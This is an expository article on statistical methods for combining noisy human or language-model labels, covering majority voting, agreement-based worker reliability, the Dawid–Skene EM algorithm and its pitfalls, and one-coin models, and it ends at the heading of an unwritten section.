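# Aggregating noisy human labels: confusion-matrix, propensity and one-coin models of workers

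## The problem of many noisy labels and no known answer

Label aggregation is the problem of combining several people's answers to the same question when those people make mistakes and the correct answer is unknown. It comes up wherever an organisation has to sort large numbers of pictures, sentences or product listings into categories. Experts are slow and expensive, so the organisation pays cheaper workers on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, asks several of them about each item, and then has to resolve their disagreements. The obvious method is to count votes. The main alternative is a statistical model that estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, trace that approach back at least to 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene gave every worker a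 separate table of error rates. Many later models simplify that table or add to it, and much of the research concerns how much detail about each worker is worth estimating.

Labels of this kind help train language models, mostly as judgements about which of two responses is better. They also provide the reference answers for evaluations, where panels of language models now do some of the judging.

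### A table with gaps

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, gives a small example in which three workers decide whether the two shop listings in each pair describe the same product. Worker 2 skips the first pair.

| Pair of listings | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | different | – | same | same |
| 2. iPad Two / Apple iPhone 4 | same | different | different | different |
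| 3. iPad Two / iPhone 4th generation | same | different | different | different |
| 4. iPad 2nd generation / Apple iPhone 4 | different | same | different | different |
| 5. iPad 2nd generation / iPhone 4th generation | different | same | different | different |
| 6. Apple iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | different | different | same | same |

In practice the last column is missing. The person who paid for the labels wants to use the other columns to infer a label for each pair, estimate the probability that this label is right, and estimate how reliable each worker is.

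Each pair in the table is an item, or a thing to be labeled. A worker is whoever or whatever supplies labels, which in other datasets may be a trained annotator or a language model. The classes are the possible answers, here "same" and "different", and K is the number of classes. The true label is an item's correct class. The models assume that every item has one, which suits product listings better than matters of taste. Redundancy is the number of labels per item, which is three for pairs 2 to 6 and two for pair 1. A gold item is one whose correct class is known from a trusted source. Pair 6 would be a gold item if someone had confirmed with the manufacturer that both listings are for the same product.

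A confusion matrix describes a worker by the probability of each answer for each true label. Zheng and colleagues give this one as an illustration:

| True label | Worker answers "same" | Worker answers "different" |
|---|---|---|
| same | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| different | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This worker recognises 80% of the matching pairs and 70% of the non-matching ones. The two rows can differ a lot in real data, because one visible difference is enough to show that two products are distinct, while a worker has to check every feature to be sure they match.

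The last definition, conditional independence, matters most. It is the assumption that, once an item's true label is fixed, one worker's error gives no information about another's. For example, the true label of pair 6 is "same", but worker 1 answered "different". Under conditional independence, that mistake makes worker 2 no more likely to answer "different" too. The workers' labels may still match often, because good workers usually give the true label.

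### Majority vote

Majority vote takes the most frequent label on each item and counts every worker equally. In the table it gets pairs 2 to 5 right and ties on pair 1. It gets pair 6 wrong, because workers 1 and 2 outvote worker 3, who was right about all six pairs.

The method does well when workers are similar, independent and better than a coin flip. With two classes and three workers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

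0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So three 80% workers make an 89.6% committee. The same sum for other accuracies and numbers of workers gives:

| Accuracy of each worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 11 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

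When workers are right less than 50% of the time, each extra worker makes the vote worse. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, point out that when workers are 90% accurate, labels after the third add little. At 70%, going from one label to three raises the vote's accuracy by about eight points. Gains of that size matter for any model trained on the labels. When the same researchers trained a classifier to recognise poisonous mushrooms, it eventually became perfect with perfect labels, but no number of examples helped when the labels were right only half the time.

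Unequal workers are where the vote breaks down. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The majority is right when the best worker is right and at least one of the others agrees, or when the best worker is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792

That is almost eleven points worse than asking the best worker alone. The loss comes from items where the two weaker workers outvote the stronger one. The stronger worker is both right and outvoted with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and both wrong and outvoted with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the outvoted answer is correct four times out of five.

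A smaller gap in accuracy can also make the majority vote worse than the best worker alone. Ipeirotis and colleagues analyze three workers with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. By their formula, when the middle worker is 70% accurate, the vote beats the best worker only if d is below roughly nine percentage points.

Majority vote also gives no usable probability that its label is right. With two equally common classes and three workers who are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous label is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one label is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single worker's answer. Majority vote returns the same label in both cases. The vote shares (100% and 67%) don't give the right probabilities either, because those depend on how accurate the workers are.

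Noisy labels matter little when they are plentiful and the task is easy. *Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024) describes CIFAR-10H, an image set with nearly fifty labels per picture and so little disagreement that majority vote is close to perfect. Its other example, LabelMe, has at most three labels per picture and overlapping classes, such as "street" and "inside city", so a single careless worker can decide the outcome.

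### Learning reliability from agreement

The natural remedy for differences in worker quality is to test workers on gold items, but someone has to pay experts for the correct answers. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) adds that workers share the answers, so the requester has to keep replacing the test.

One can estimate workers' reliability even without gold items, because workers who often agree with the others are probably better, provided that their errors are independent. In the product table, leaving out the tied pair, worker 3 agrees with the majority on four pairs out of five and the other two workers on three out of five. Zheng and colleagues work through a simple method that uses this small difference. It takes the majority answers as provisional, counts each worker's departures from them, gives more weight to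 workers with fewer departures, and votes again. If the tie on pair 1 is broken as "same", workers 1, 2 and 3 have three, two and one departures and receive weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. Worker 3's answer on pair 6 now outweighs the other two workers' answers, and all six labels are correct. The algorithm for fitting the Dawid–Skene model similarly alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the workers' reliability.

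The example is fragile because six items are too few. If the tie had gone to "different", each worker would have had exactly two departures, all three weights would have been equal, and the second vote would have had no basis for favoring one worker over another.

With more items the argument becomes exact. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the accuracies of three workers on a two-class task, and q₁₂ for the rate at which workers 1 and 2 agree. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

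q₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which rearranges to 2q₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three workers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Joglekar and colleagues solve them. In terms of accuracy, their solution reads

2a₁ − 1 = √[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)],

with matching expressions for the other two. Take the 90%, 60% and 60% workers again. The best one agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the two weaker ones agree with each other on 52%. The square root is then √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, so a₁ = 0.9, and the same steps return 0.6 for the others. The agreement rates alone are enough to recover every accuracy, with no correct answer in sight.

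Sample size is one of three problems. An agreement rate of 52% measured on 100 shared items has a standard error of about five points, so it can't be distinguished from the 50% expected from pure guessing, and the formula divides by a number very close to zero. Gold items don't remove this problem. Joglekar and colleagues compare a worker who gets one item wrong out of three with one who gets ten wrong out of thirty. The best estimate of the error rate is one third for both, but only the second estimate is reliable enough to justify firing the worker.

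With two classes, agreement rates also stay the same if every worker's accuracy is swapped with their error rate. Workers with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would agree exactly as often as the 90%, 60% and 60% workers, so taking the positive square root assumes that people are mostly better than chance. A few gold items can replace that assumption. *HERO* (2026), a method for evaluating generative models, comes with a proof that the usual fitting algorithm recovers the true reliabilities when it starts from gold items, but may fail to without them. With three or more classes, agreement alone can be enough in theory. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, agreement rates determine the reliabilities even when every worker is worse than chance, as long as at least three of them are not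 purely guessing.

People rightly worry most about dependent errors. Suppose the two 60% workers secretly share one set of answers. They now agree on every item, and each still agrees with the 90% worker 58% of the time. The same formula then gives the copiers an accuracy of 100% and the best worker 58%. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

Workers can make the same errors without copying one another. Items that are hard for everybody have this effect to a lesser degree. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) shows that when workers share a prejudice unrelated to the true labels and there are no gold items, any scheme that relies on agreement has an equilibrium in which everyone reports the prejudice, even the well-informed workers. Teaching assistants who expect a reward for matching one another's exam grades are in roughly this position. Language models used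 as judges may be more prone to shared errors than people are. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompt templates as sources of common failures.

The method can still be useful when the assumption is somewhat wrong. Rozza and colleagues combined nine small language models on 1,560 test questions, weighting each model by a reliability estimated only from agreement among the models. The combination answered 76.9% of the questions correctly, two percentage points more than the best single model. Fitting the weights on known answers instead brought no statistically significant improvement.

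### Two shapes of label set

How much these problems matter depends on how many labels each worker has supplied, which varies greatly between real label sets. The sets below all come from paid crowds. The product pairs are from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest are from *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015). Entity linking means deciding whether a web page describes a name in a news article.

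| Label set | Workers | Items | Labels per item | Labels per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking, workers in India | 25 | 2,040 | 5.5 | 448 |
| Entity linking, workers in the US | 74 | 2,040 | 6.0 | 165 |
| Product pairs | 176 | 8,315 | 3.0 | 142 |
| Weather tweets, second collection | 110 | 300 | 20.0 | 55 |
| Weather tweets, original collection | 461 | 300 | 5.7 | 3.7 |

The two weather rows cover the same 300 tweets, so the difference in shape comes from how the requester recruits workers and how long they stay, not from the task. With five weather classes, a full confusion matrix has 20 free numbers. An average of 3.7 labels per worker is too few to estimate them, whereas 448 would give some basis for an estimate.

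In most crowds, a few people do most of the work, so the average number of labels per worker overstates how much a typical worker has labelled. Those few workers can be measured well, but little is known about the rest. In three large image-annotation projects that *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) covers, the busiest 20% of workers did between 89% and 92% of the work. Zheng and colleagues found the same long tail in all five of their label sets. *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2018) describes a set of websites rated for adult content in which the average worker labelled less than 1% of the sites and at least one worker labelled only one.

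Panels of language models, by contrast, have few workers with many labels each, because a model can label every item. *VoirDire* (2026) uses the same 20 model judges on all of its binary and preference data sets. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes a majority vote of three judges on about 280,000 responses, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them. With that many labels per judge, the sampling error in the agreement rates is negligible, and 20 or even 200 parameters per judge would be easy to estimate. The remaining error is the kind that copiers cause, and labeling more responses with the same three judges would not reduce it.

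## Estimating a confusion matrix for every worker: the Dawid–Skene algorithm

The usual way to fit a confusion matrix for every worker comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure how often individual clinicians make mistakes in patient records when nobody has the true answer. In their data, five anesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's fitness for general anesthesia from 1 to 4. The first anesthetist read every form three times, some weeks apart, and the others read it once, which makes seven ratings per patient and 315 in all. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) reprint the data in full in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*.

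If someone knew the true grades, estimating the error rates would only take counting. A rough count is possible anyway. Put every patient in the grade that most of the seven ratings support (patient 12 is tied between 2 and 3 and goes to 2 here), and anesthetist 2's ratings come out like this:

| Majority grade | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 patients) | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
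| 2 (20 patients) | 1 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 (6 patients) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 (1 patient) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anesthetist 2 disagrees with the majority 13 times, always by one grade, and 12 of those 13 ratings are higher than the majority's. Anesthetist 5 disagrees eight times, four in each direction. A single accuracy for each doctor (71% and 82%) would not show this difference. Of the eleven patients whom anesthetist 2 rated 3, seven have a majority grade of 2, so a 3 from this doctor is better evidence for grade 2 than for grade 3.

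The weakness of the count is that it trusts the majority completely. The Dawid–Skene algorithm uses a similar count only as its starting point.

### The model and its likelihood

The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The first is p(k), the share of items whose true class is k. The second is π_w(k, l), the probability that worker w answers l when the true class is k. For each worker, these probabilities form a confusion matrix with one row per true class.

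Suppose item i truly belongs to class k. Because the workers' errors are conditionally independent, the probability of seeing this class together with all the item's labels is a plain product:

p(k) × ∏_w π_w(k, y_iw)

Here y_iw is worker w's label on item i, and the product runs only over the workers who labeled the item. The true class is unknown, so the probability of the labels alone is the sum of this expression over all K classes. Multiplying over the items gives the likelihood:

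L = ∏_i Σ_k [ p(k) ∏_w π_w(k, y_iw) ]

The best-fitting shares and matrices maximize L. In the 1979 data, the first anesthetist's three readings of a form enter L as three separate factors, so the model assumes that an earlier mistake doesn't make the doctor more likely to repeat it.

Each of the K rows in a worker's matrix has K entries that add up to 1, so each worker has K(K − 1) free parameters. The class shares add another K − 1 for the whole data set. With five anesthetists and four grades, the model has 5 × 12 + 3 = 63 parameters. There are five ratings for each parameter, a ratio that Swartz and colleagues call small. Crowdsourced data can have far fewer labels per parameter. For the original weather-tweet collection, the model would have to estimate 9,224 parameters from about 1,700 labels.

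### The fitting loop

The sum inside the product is what makes L awkward to maximize, and it is there only because the classes are unknown. Suppose for a moment that they were known, and let T_ik be 1 if item i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the likelihood would then split into separate pieces:

Σ_i Σ_k T_ik [ log p(k) + Σ_w log π_w(k, y_iw) ]

The log-likelihood has a separate term for each row of each worker's matrix. If worker w gave label l to n(l) items of class k, the term for row k is Σ_l n(l) log π_w(k, l), and the row must add up to 1. At the maximum, n(l)/π_w(k, l) is the same for every l, because otherwise moving a little probability from one label to another would raise the log-likelihood. The best estimate of π_w(k, l) is therefore the observed proportion, n(l)/Σ_j n(j), as in the count for anesthetist 2.

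Expectation–maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with unobserved quantities, replaces the unknown zeros and ones by probabilities. For this model the loop runs as follows:

1. Set each T_ik to the share of item i's labels that are k.
2. Estimate each class share as the average of T_ik over the items.
3. Estimate each π_w(k, l) as the total of T_ik over the items that worker w labeled l, divided by the total of T_ik over all the items that worker w labeled.
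4. Recompute each T_ik by Bayes' rule, as p(k) ∏_w π_w(k, y_iw) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

No round of this loop can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". The current class probabilities define a lower bound on log L that equals log L at the current parameters. Steps 2 and 3 find the parameters that maximize this bound. Because log L is never below the bound, it rises at least as much as the bound does.

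EM is one way to maximize this likelihood, but the model can be fitted without it. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, sums the true class out of the likelihood and passes the result to a general-purpose optimizer. With flat priors, this gives the same answer as EM. The program adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which is sensible in any implementation because a product of many small probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent.

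### One step by hand

Take an item with two possible classes, 1 and 0, and three workers whose current estimates are:

| Worker | Accuracy on class 1 | Accuracy on class 0 | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |

If the true class is 1, A and B are right and C is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252. If the true class is 0, A and B are wrong and C is right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.057. With equally common classes, the probability of class 1 is

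0.252 / (0.252 + 0.057) = 0.82.

If only a fifth of the items belong to class 1, each product needs its class share:

(0.2 × 0.252) / (0.2 × 0.252 + 0.8 × 0.057) = 0.0504 / 0.0960 = 0.525, or about 0.53.

C's dissenting vote of 0 is fairly weak evidence against class 1, even though C is 95% accurate on class 0, because C also labels 40% of class 1 items as 0. The vote multiplies the odds of class 1 by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. A vote of 1 from C would have multiplied them by 0.6/0.05, or 12.

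The class share matters when comparing software. The EM formulas in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) assume equally common classes, so they would give 0.82 here even if class 1 were rare.

The probability of 0.525 now goes into the next estimate of the matrices. The item adds 0.525 of a correct answer to A's row for class 1 and 0.475 of a mistake to A's row for class 0. For C it adds 0.525 of a mistake and 0.475 of a correct answer. Suppose A has labeled three other items as well, with these class probabilities:

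| Item | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 0 | A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item above | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Total | 1.825 | 2.175 | |

A's new accuracy on class 1 is (0.525 + 0.95)/1.825 = 0.81, and on class 0 it is (0.70 + 0.95)/2.175 = 0.76. If these four were the only items, the new share of class 1 would be 1.825/4 = 0.46. An item whose probability of being class 1 is near 0.5 adds almost the same amount to both rows of a worker's confusion matrix, so the contrast between the rows comes mostly from items with probabilities near 0 or 1.

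### When the labels determine the matrices

Two workers are not enough to estimate the model's parameters. With two classes, they can give four pairs of answers, which provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (two accuracies for each worker and one class share). *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers partly because two fallible observers leave the error rates undetermined however many patients they see. With three workers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

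Matching the counts is necessary but not sufficient. Zhang and colleagues use a sufficient condition that also covers sparse data, where there may not be three workers who labeled every item. They divide the workers into three groups and average the matrices within each group. If every class occurs, and no row of any group's average matrix is a weighted combination of its other rows, then the rates at which the groups' labels occur together determine the shares and the matrices, apart from the names of the classes. The condition on the rows fails if, for instance, nobody in a group can tell a "street" picture from an "inside city" picture. The two rows are then identical, and the group's labels provide no evidence for distinguishing the two classes.

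The exception for class names is the same ambiguity that lets agreement rates fit accuracies of 10% as well as 90%. In the example with workers A, B and C, class 1 has a share of 0.2. If we swap the names of the two true classes but leave the votes unchanged, that share becomes 0.8, and the workers' accuracies on classes 1 and 0 become (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.05, 0.4). Every pattern of votes still has exactly the same probability. With K classes there are K! equally good solutions of this kind, or 24 for the anesthetists' four grades.

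A complete exchange of the classes is easy to spot because almost all the workers appear worse than chance, and the fitted share of class 1 is 80% even though fewer than a third of the votes are for it. A fit that exchanges two similar classes out of twenty is easier to miss.

The remedy is again to assume that workers are mostly better than chance, now in a form that applies to whole confusion matrices. Zhang and colleagues assume that within each group the average worker gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, so individual workers can be worse than that. Swartz and colleagues impose a similar inequality on every anesthetist separately. For ordered grades, they also consider a stricter rule that errors become rarer the further they are from the truth. These per-worker rules would misdescribe someone who reliably mixes up two classes. If a comparison with trusted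 answers reveals such a worker, Swartz and colleagues suggest swapping those two labels in the worker's data before fitting, which preserves information that would be lost by discarding the worker.

### How a fit goes wrong

Even when enough data would determine the parameters, a real data set may be too small. The 1979 fit already has this problem. These are four of its patients, with the probability that maximum likelihood gives to the favored grade:

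| Patient | Anesthetist 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fitted grade | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |

The ratings for patients 3, 7 and 36 each split four to three, but the model assigns one answer for each patient a probability close to 1. For patient 36, this is the answer that received only three of the seven ratings.

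The certainty comes from estimated error rates of zero, as with patient 3. Anesthetist 5 never gave a 2 to any of the 18 patients with a majority grade of 1, so the estimated rate of that mistake is exactly zero. Anesthetist 5 gave patient 3 a 2, so the product for grade 1 is zero and that grade is ruled out, whatever the other ratings are. But a doctor who made this mistake 15% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none in 18 patients, so the data don't justify a zero.

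In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for this model, and give this as one reason to prefer a Bayesian version. Priors on the matrices keep the entries away from zero. With the priors Swartz and colleagues tried, the probability that patient 3 is a grade 2 falls to between 0.43 and 0.89.

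An estimate of zero is also permanent. Once π_w(k, l) is estimated as zero, every item that worker w labeled l gets probability zero for class k, so the next count for that entry is zero too. The starting values can therefore decide the result, as they do for patient 36.

When the algorithm starts from vote shares, patient 36 begins at 57% for grade 3 and 43% for grade 4. One round of the loop raises the probability of grade 4 to 98%, mainly because anesthetists 1, 2 and 4 rarely give a 4 to patients who look like grade 3. Anesthetist 1 gave a 4 to only two patients, 11 and 36. As both settle into grade 4, the estimated rate at which this doctor gives a 4 to grade 3 patients goes to zero, so patient 36 can't return to grade 3.

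If the algorithm starts from hard majority votes instead, patient 36 begins as a definite grade 3. Patient 11 is then the only patient in grade 4, and all seven of that patient's ratings are 4s. Every anesthetist's estimated probability of giving a grade 4 patient any other grade is therefore zero. Because patient 36 has four 3s, these estimates rule out grade 4, and the loop stops with patient 36 in grade 3.

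These are two local optima of the likelihood, meaning that no small change to the estimates increases it. EM stops at whichever one it reaches, a limitation that Dawid and Skene themselves pointed out. Swartz and colleagues suspect that the 1979 answer resulted from this kind of convergence problem. Their Bayesian fits put patient 36 in grade 3 with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98.

A better search for the maximum would probably not have helped. If we hold the other patients at their majority grades and re-estimate the matrices each time, the likelihood is about seven times higher with patient 36 in grade 4 than in grade 3. The problem is that the maximum itself depends on a grade with two patients.

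Such trouble usually arises with rare classes, because a worker's row for a class is estimated only from items of that class. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared error of a row shrinks no faster than one over the expected number of labels the worker has given to items of that class. A worker who has given 200 labels has given only about four to items of a class with a 2% share, which is too few to estimate a row of five probabilities reliably.

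If the estimated share of a class reaches zero, it stays at zero, because step 4 multiplies by that share in every later round. A program may then report an undefined row (zero divided by zero) or keep the old row without a warning. A fitted share far below the class's share of the votes is a reason to check the items that moved to other classes.

Workers with few labels cause similar problems when many of them are unreliable. Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, simulated 100 workers labeling 1,000 two-class items, with up to half of the workers adversarial, meaning they tended to give the wrong answer. With 100 labels per worker, the Dawid–Skene model stayed accurate even when nearly half were adversaries, but with two or ten labels per worker its accuracy was close to chance. Poorly estimated matrices don't account for all of that drop,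 because ten labels from each of 100 workers is only one label per item on average, which leaves very little agreement for any method to learn from.

The model can still be overconfident when each worker gives many labels, because it assumes that a worker's error rates are the same on every item of a class, when some items are harder than others. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) find that the model fails to reproduce features of real rating data for this reason, and they add effects for each item's difficulty and for how easy it is to guess.

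A few simple checks can reveal several of these faults. One can fit the model from several starting points, compare the final likelihoods, and see which items changed class between fits. One can also list the matrix entries at 0 or 1 with the number of labels used to estimate each row. If most of these entries are estimated from fewer than twenty labels, a class probability of 1.00 is little evidence that an item belongs to that class.

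### Better starting values

Zhang and colleagues tackle local optima by computing a good starting point directly from the data. Their method is spectral, which means that it relies on decompositions similar to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix, and it needs no initial guess at the labels. It goes through five steps before EM begins:

1. Split the workers at random into three groups, and average each group's labels on each item, so that a group behaves like one composite worker.
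2. Measure how often each combination of labels occurs together across the groups, first for pairs of groups and then for all three.
3. Decompose these tables into K components. Each component gives one class's share and the typical labels that a group gives to items of that class.
4. Name each component after its most frequent label, which is where the assumption about average workers comes in.
5. Recover every individual worker's matrix from the way that worker's labels line up with the averages of another group.

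This extends the three-worker agreement argument from single accuracies to whole confusion matrices, so it needs the three-way table as well as the pairwise ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough workers and items, a single round of EM from this starting point labels every item correctly with high probability. The number of items in the guarantee is not a practical guide, because it grows with the fifth power of the number of classes and the thirteenth power of a measure of how poorly the groups distinguish the classes. If that measure doubles, the required number of items rises by a factor of 8,192. Zhang and colleagues say this dependence might be improvable.

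In their experiments, the spectral start made almost no difference to the final labels. On simulated data with 100 workers and 1,000 items, where each worker labeled about a fifth of the items, the error was 7.64% from the spectral start and 7.65% from a majority-vote start, although the spectral start needed fewer rounds. On five real data sets, the spectral start was better on two, worse on two and tied on one. The largest gap was one percentage point, or about one picture, on a set of 108 bird pictures.

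Majority vote also takes less computation, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) points out. It remains a reasonable default for crowds that are mostly better than chance, preferably as vote shares, which create fewer permanent zeros than hard votes. The spectral start seems most useful as a check. If the two starts end at different peaks, either the data don't determine the answer or the majority was unreliable.

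### Hard assignment

EM can take many rounds because class probabilities often approach their final values slowly. In *Fast Dawid-Skene*, Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) speed it up by giving each item's most probable class a weight of 1 and every other class a weight of 0 after each probability step. The next matrix estimate then uses ordinary counts. Each round takes about as long as before, so the speedup comes entirely from needing fewer rounds. In their tests, the algorithm ran up to 7.84 times faster than the original, with similar accuracy. They also prove that it converges at a linear rate if it starts close enough to a local maximum, but this doesn't guarantee that the maximum is the right one.

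Rounding discards the uncertainty that the original algorithm keeps. The item with a 0.525 probability of class 1 would count as a full class 1 item, adding one mistake to C's count instead of about half of one. Sinha and colleagues also start from hard majority votes, so on the 1979 data their version would leave patient 36 in grade 3, while the original algorithm puts that patient in grade 4.

Rounding distorts the estimates most for rare classes. Suppose A, B and C label a large set of items, of which 5% belong to class 1, and the algorithm starts from the true matrices and the true share. An item reaches a 50% probability of class 1 only if A and C both vote for class 1. That happens for 54% of the true class 1 items and 1% of the others, so rounding puts 3.65% of the items in class 1. In the next estimate, A and C both appear to be 100% accurate on class 1, although their real accuracies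 are 90% and 60%, because every class 1 item that either of them missed has moved to class 0. The original algorithm would have kept the average probability of class 1 at 5%.

For large, fairly balanced label sets that need quick answers, such as user reports of harmful posts, the speed may be worth this bias. The bias outweighs the speed when estimating error rates or the share of a rare class. Sinha and colleagues also offer a hybrid of the two algorithms, designed to keep most of the speed and the original's better likelihood.

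## Describing each worker by a single accuracy: the one-coin model

A full confusion matrix is unreliable mainly where a row is estimated from only a few labels. The one-coin model replaces the separate rows with a single accuracy for worker w, p_w, the probability of a correct label whatever the item's true class. The remaining probability is split evenly, so each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability (1 − p_w)/(K − 1). With three classes and an accuracy of 0.8, every diagonal entry of the matrix is 0.8 and every other entry is 0.1. The name comes from the idea that a worker tosses the same biased coin for every item, and the result determines whether the label is correct.

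The one-coin model can describe a real person poorly. For anesthetist 2, it would spread the errors on grade 2 patients evenly over grades 1, 3 and 4, although seven of the eight errors were 3s. The model may still lead to better labels when there are too few ratings to measure such a habit.

### From one number to a full table

Li and Yu describe an intermediate model, which they call class-conditional. It gives a worker a separate accuracy for each true class but still spreads the errors for each class evenly over the wrong labels.

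| Model | Numbers per worker | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class-conditional | K | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Full confusion matrix | K(K − 1) | 2 | 20 | 380 |

For the original weather-tweet collection, the one-coin model has 465 parameters in place of 9,224, counting the class shares.

With two classes, each row of the matrix has only one wrong label, so the class-conditional model and the full matrix are the same. This is the two-coin model, in which a worker has one accuracy for each true class. Describing worker C from the hand calculation requires both accuracies, 60% on class 1 and 95% on class 0. If the classes are equally common, C's overall accuracy is 77.5%. A one-coin model using that figure would give too little weight to C's votes of 1, multiplying the odds of class 1 by 3.4 instead of 12, and too much weight to C's votes of 0, multiplying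 the same odds by 0.29 instead of 0.42.

C's single accuracy also depends on the mix of items. It rises to 88% when only a fifth of the items belong to class 1, although C's behavior is the same. An accuracy measured on one label set may therefore be wrong for another with different class shares, unless the worker is equally accurate on every class.

### The best vote when accuracies are known

Suppose that we know every worker's accuracy and that the classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k is proportional to a product with one factor per worker: p_w if the worker chose k, and (1 − p_w)/(K − 1) if not. We can divide this by the product of (1 − p_w)/(K − 1) over all the workers on the item, because that number is the same for every class. Only the workers who chose k still contribute, and the logarithm of the result is a score for class k:

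score(k) = Σ log[ p_w(K − 1) / (1 − p_w) ], summed over the workers who chose k.

Choosing the class with the highest score gives the fewest errors on average, because that class is the most probable. This rule is a weighted vote in which each worker's weight is the log-odds of being right, plus log(K − 1). If the classes are not equally common, each class's score also includes the logarithm of its share. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, credit the two-class rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and extend the proof to workers who skip items.

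| Accuracy | Weight, K = 2 | Weight, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.58 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.98 |

With two classes, a 90% accurate worker has a weight of 2.20 and a 60% accurate worker has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six 60% workers to outvote one 90% worker. With one 90% worker and two 60% workers, the weighted vote always follows the 90% worker and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the majority vote. The two weaker workers still affect the probability that the answer is correct, which is 95% when both agree with the best worker and 80% when both disagree.

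Adding classes makes the weights more equal, because every weight includes the same term, log(K − 1). With five classes, two 60% workers who choose the same label tie with the 90% worker, and with six they outweigh that worker. Workers who err independently rarely choose the same wrong answer when there are many, so their agreement is stronger evidence than on a yes-or-no question. For the same reason, a worker with 40% accuracy is useful when there are five classes. With two classes, that worker's weight is negative, so the vote counts for the other class.

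The weights can be badly wrong when the accuracies are estimates. A worker who matches the consensus on all three items they labeled has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, and so decides those items alone. Li and Yu propose the weight Kp − 1 instead, which is proportional to the log-odds weight for workers near chance but cannot exceed K − 1. They alternate between voting and reweighting, as in the correction of the product table, until the labels stop changing. In their simulations with three classes and 31 workers, this was as accurate as EM and took less time.

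### Estimating the accuracies with EM

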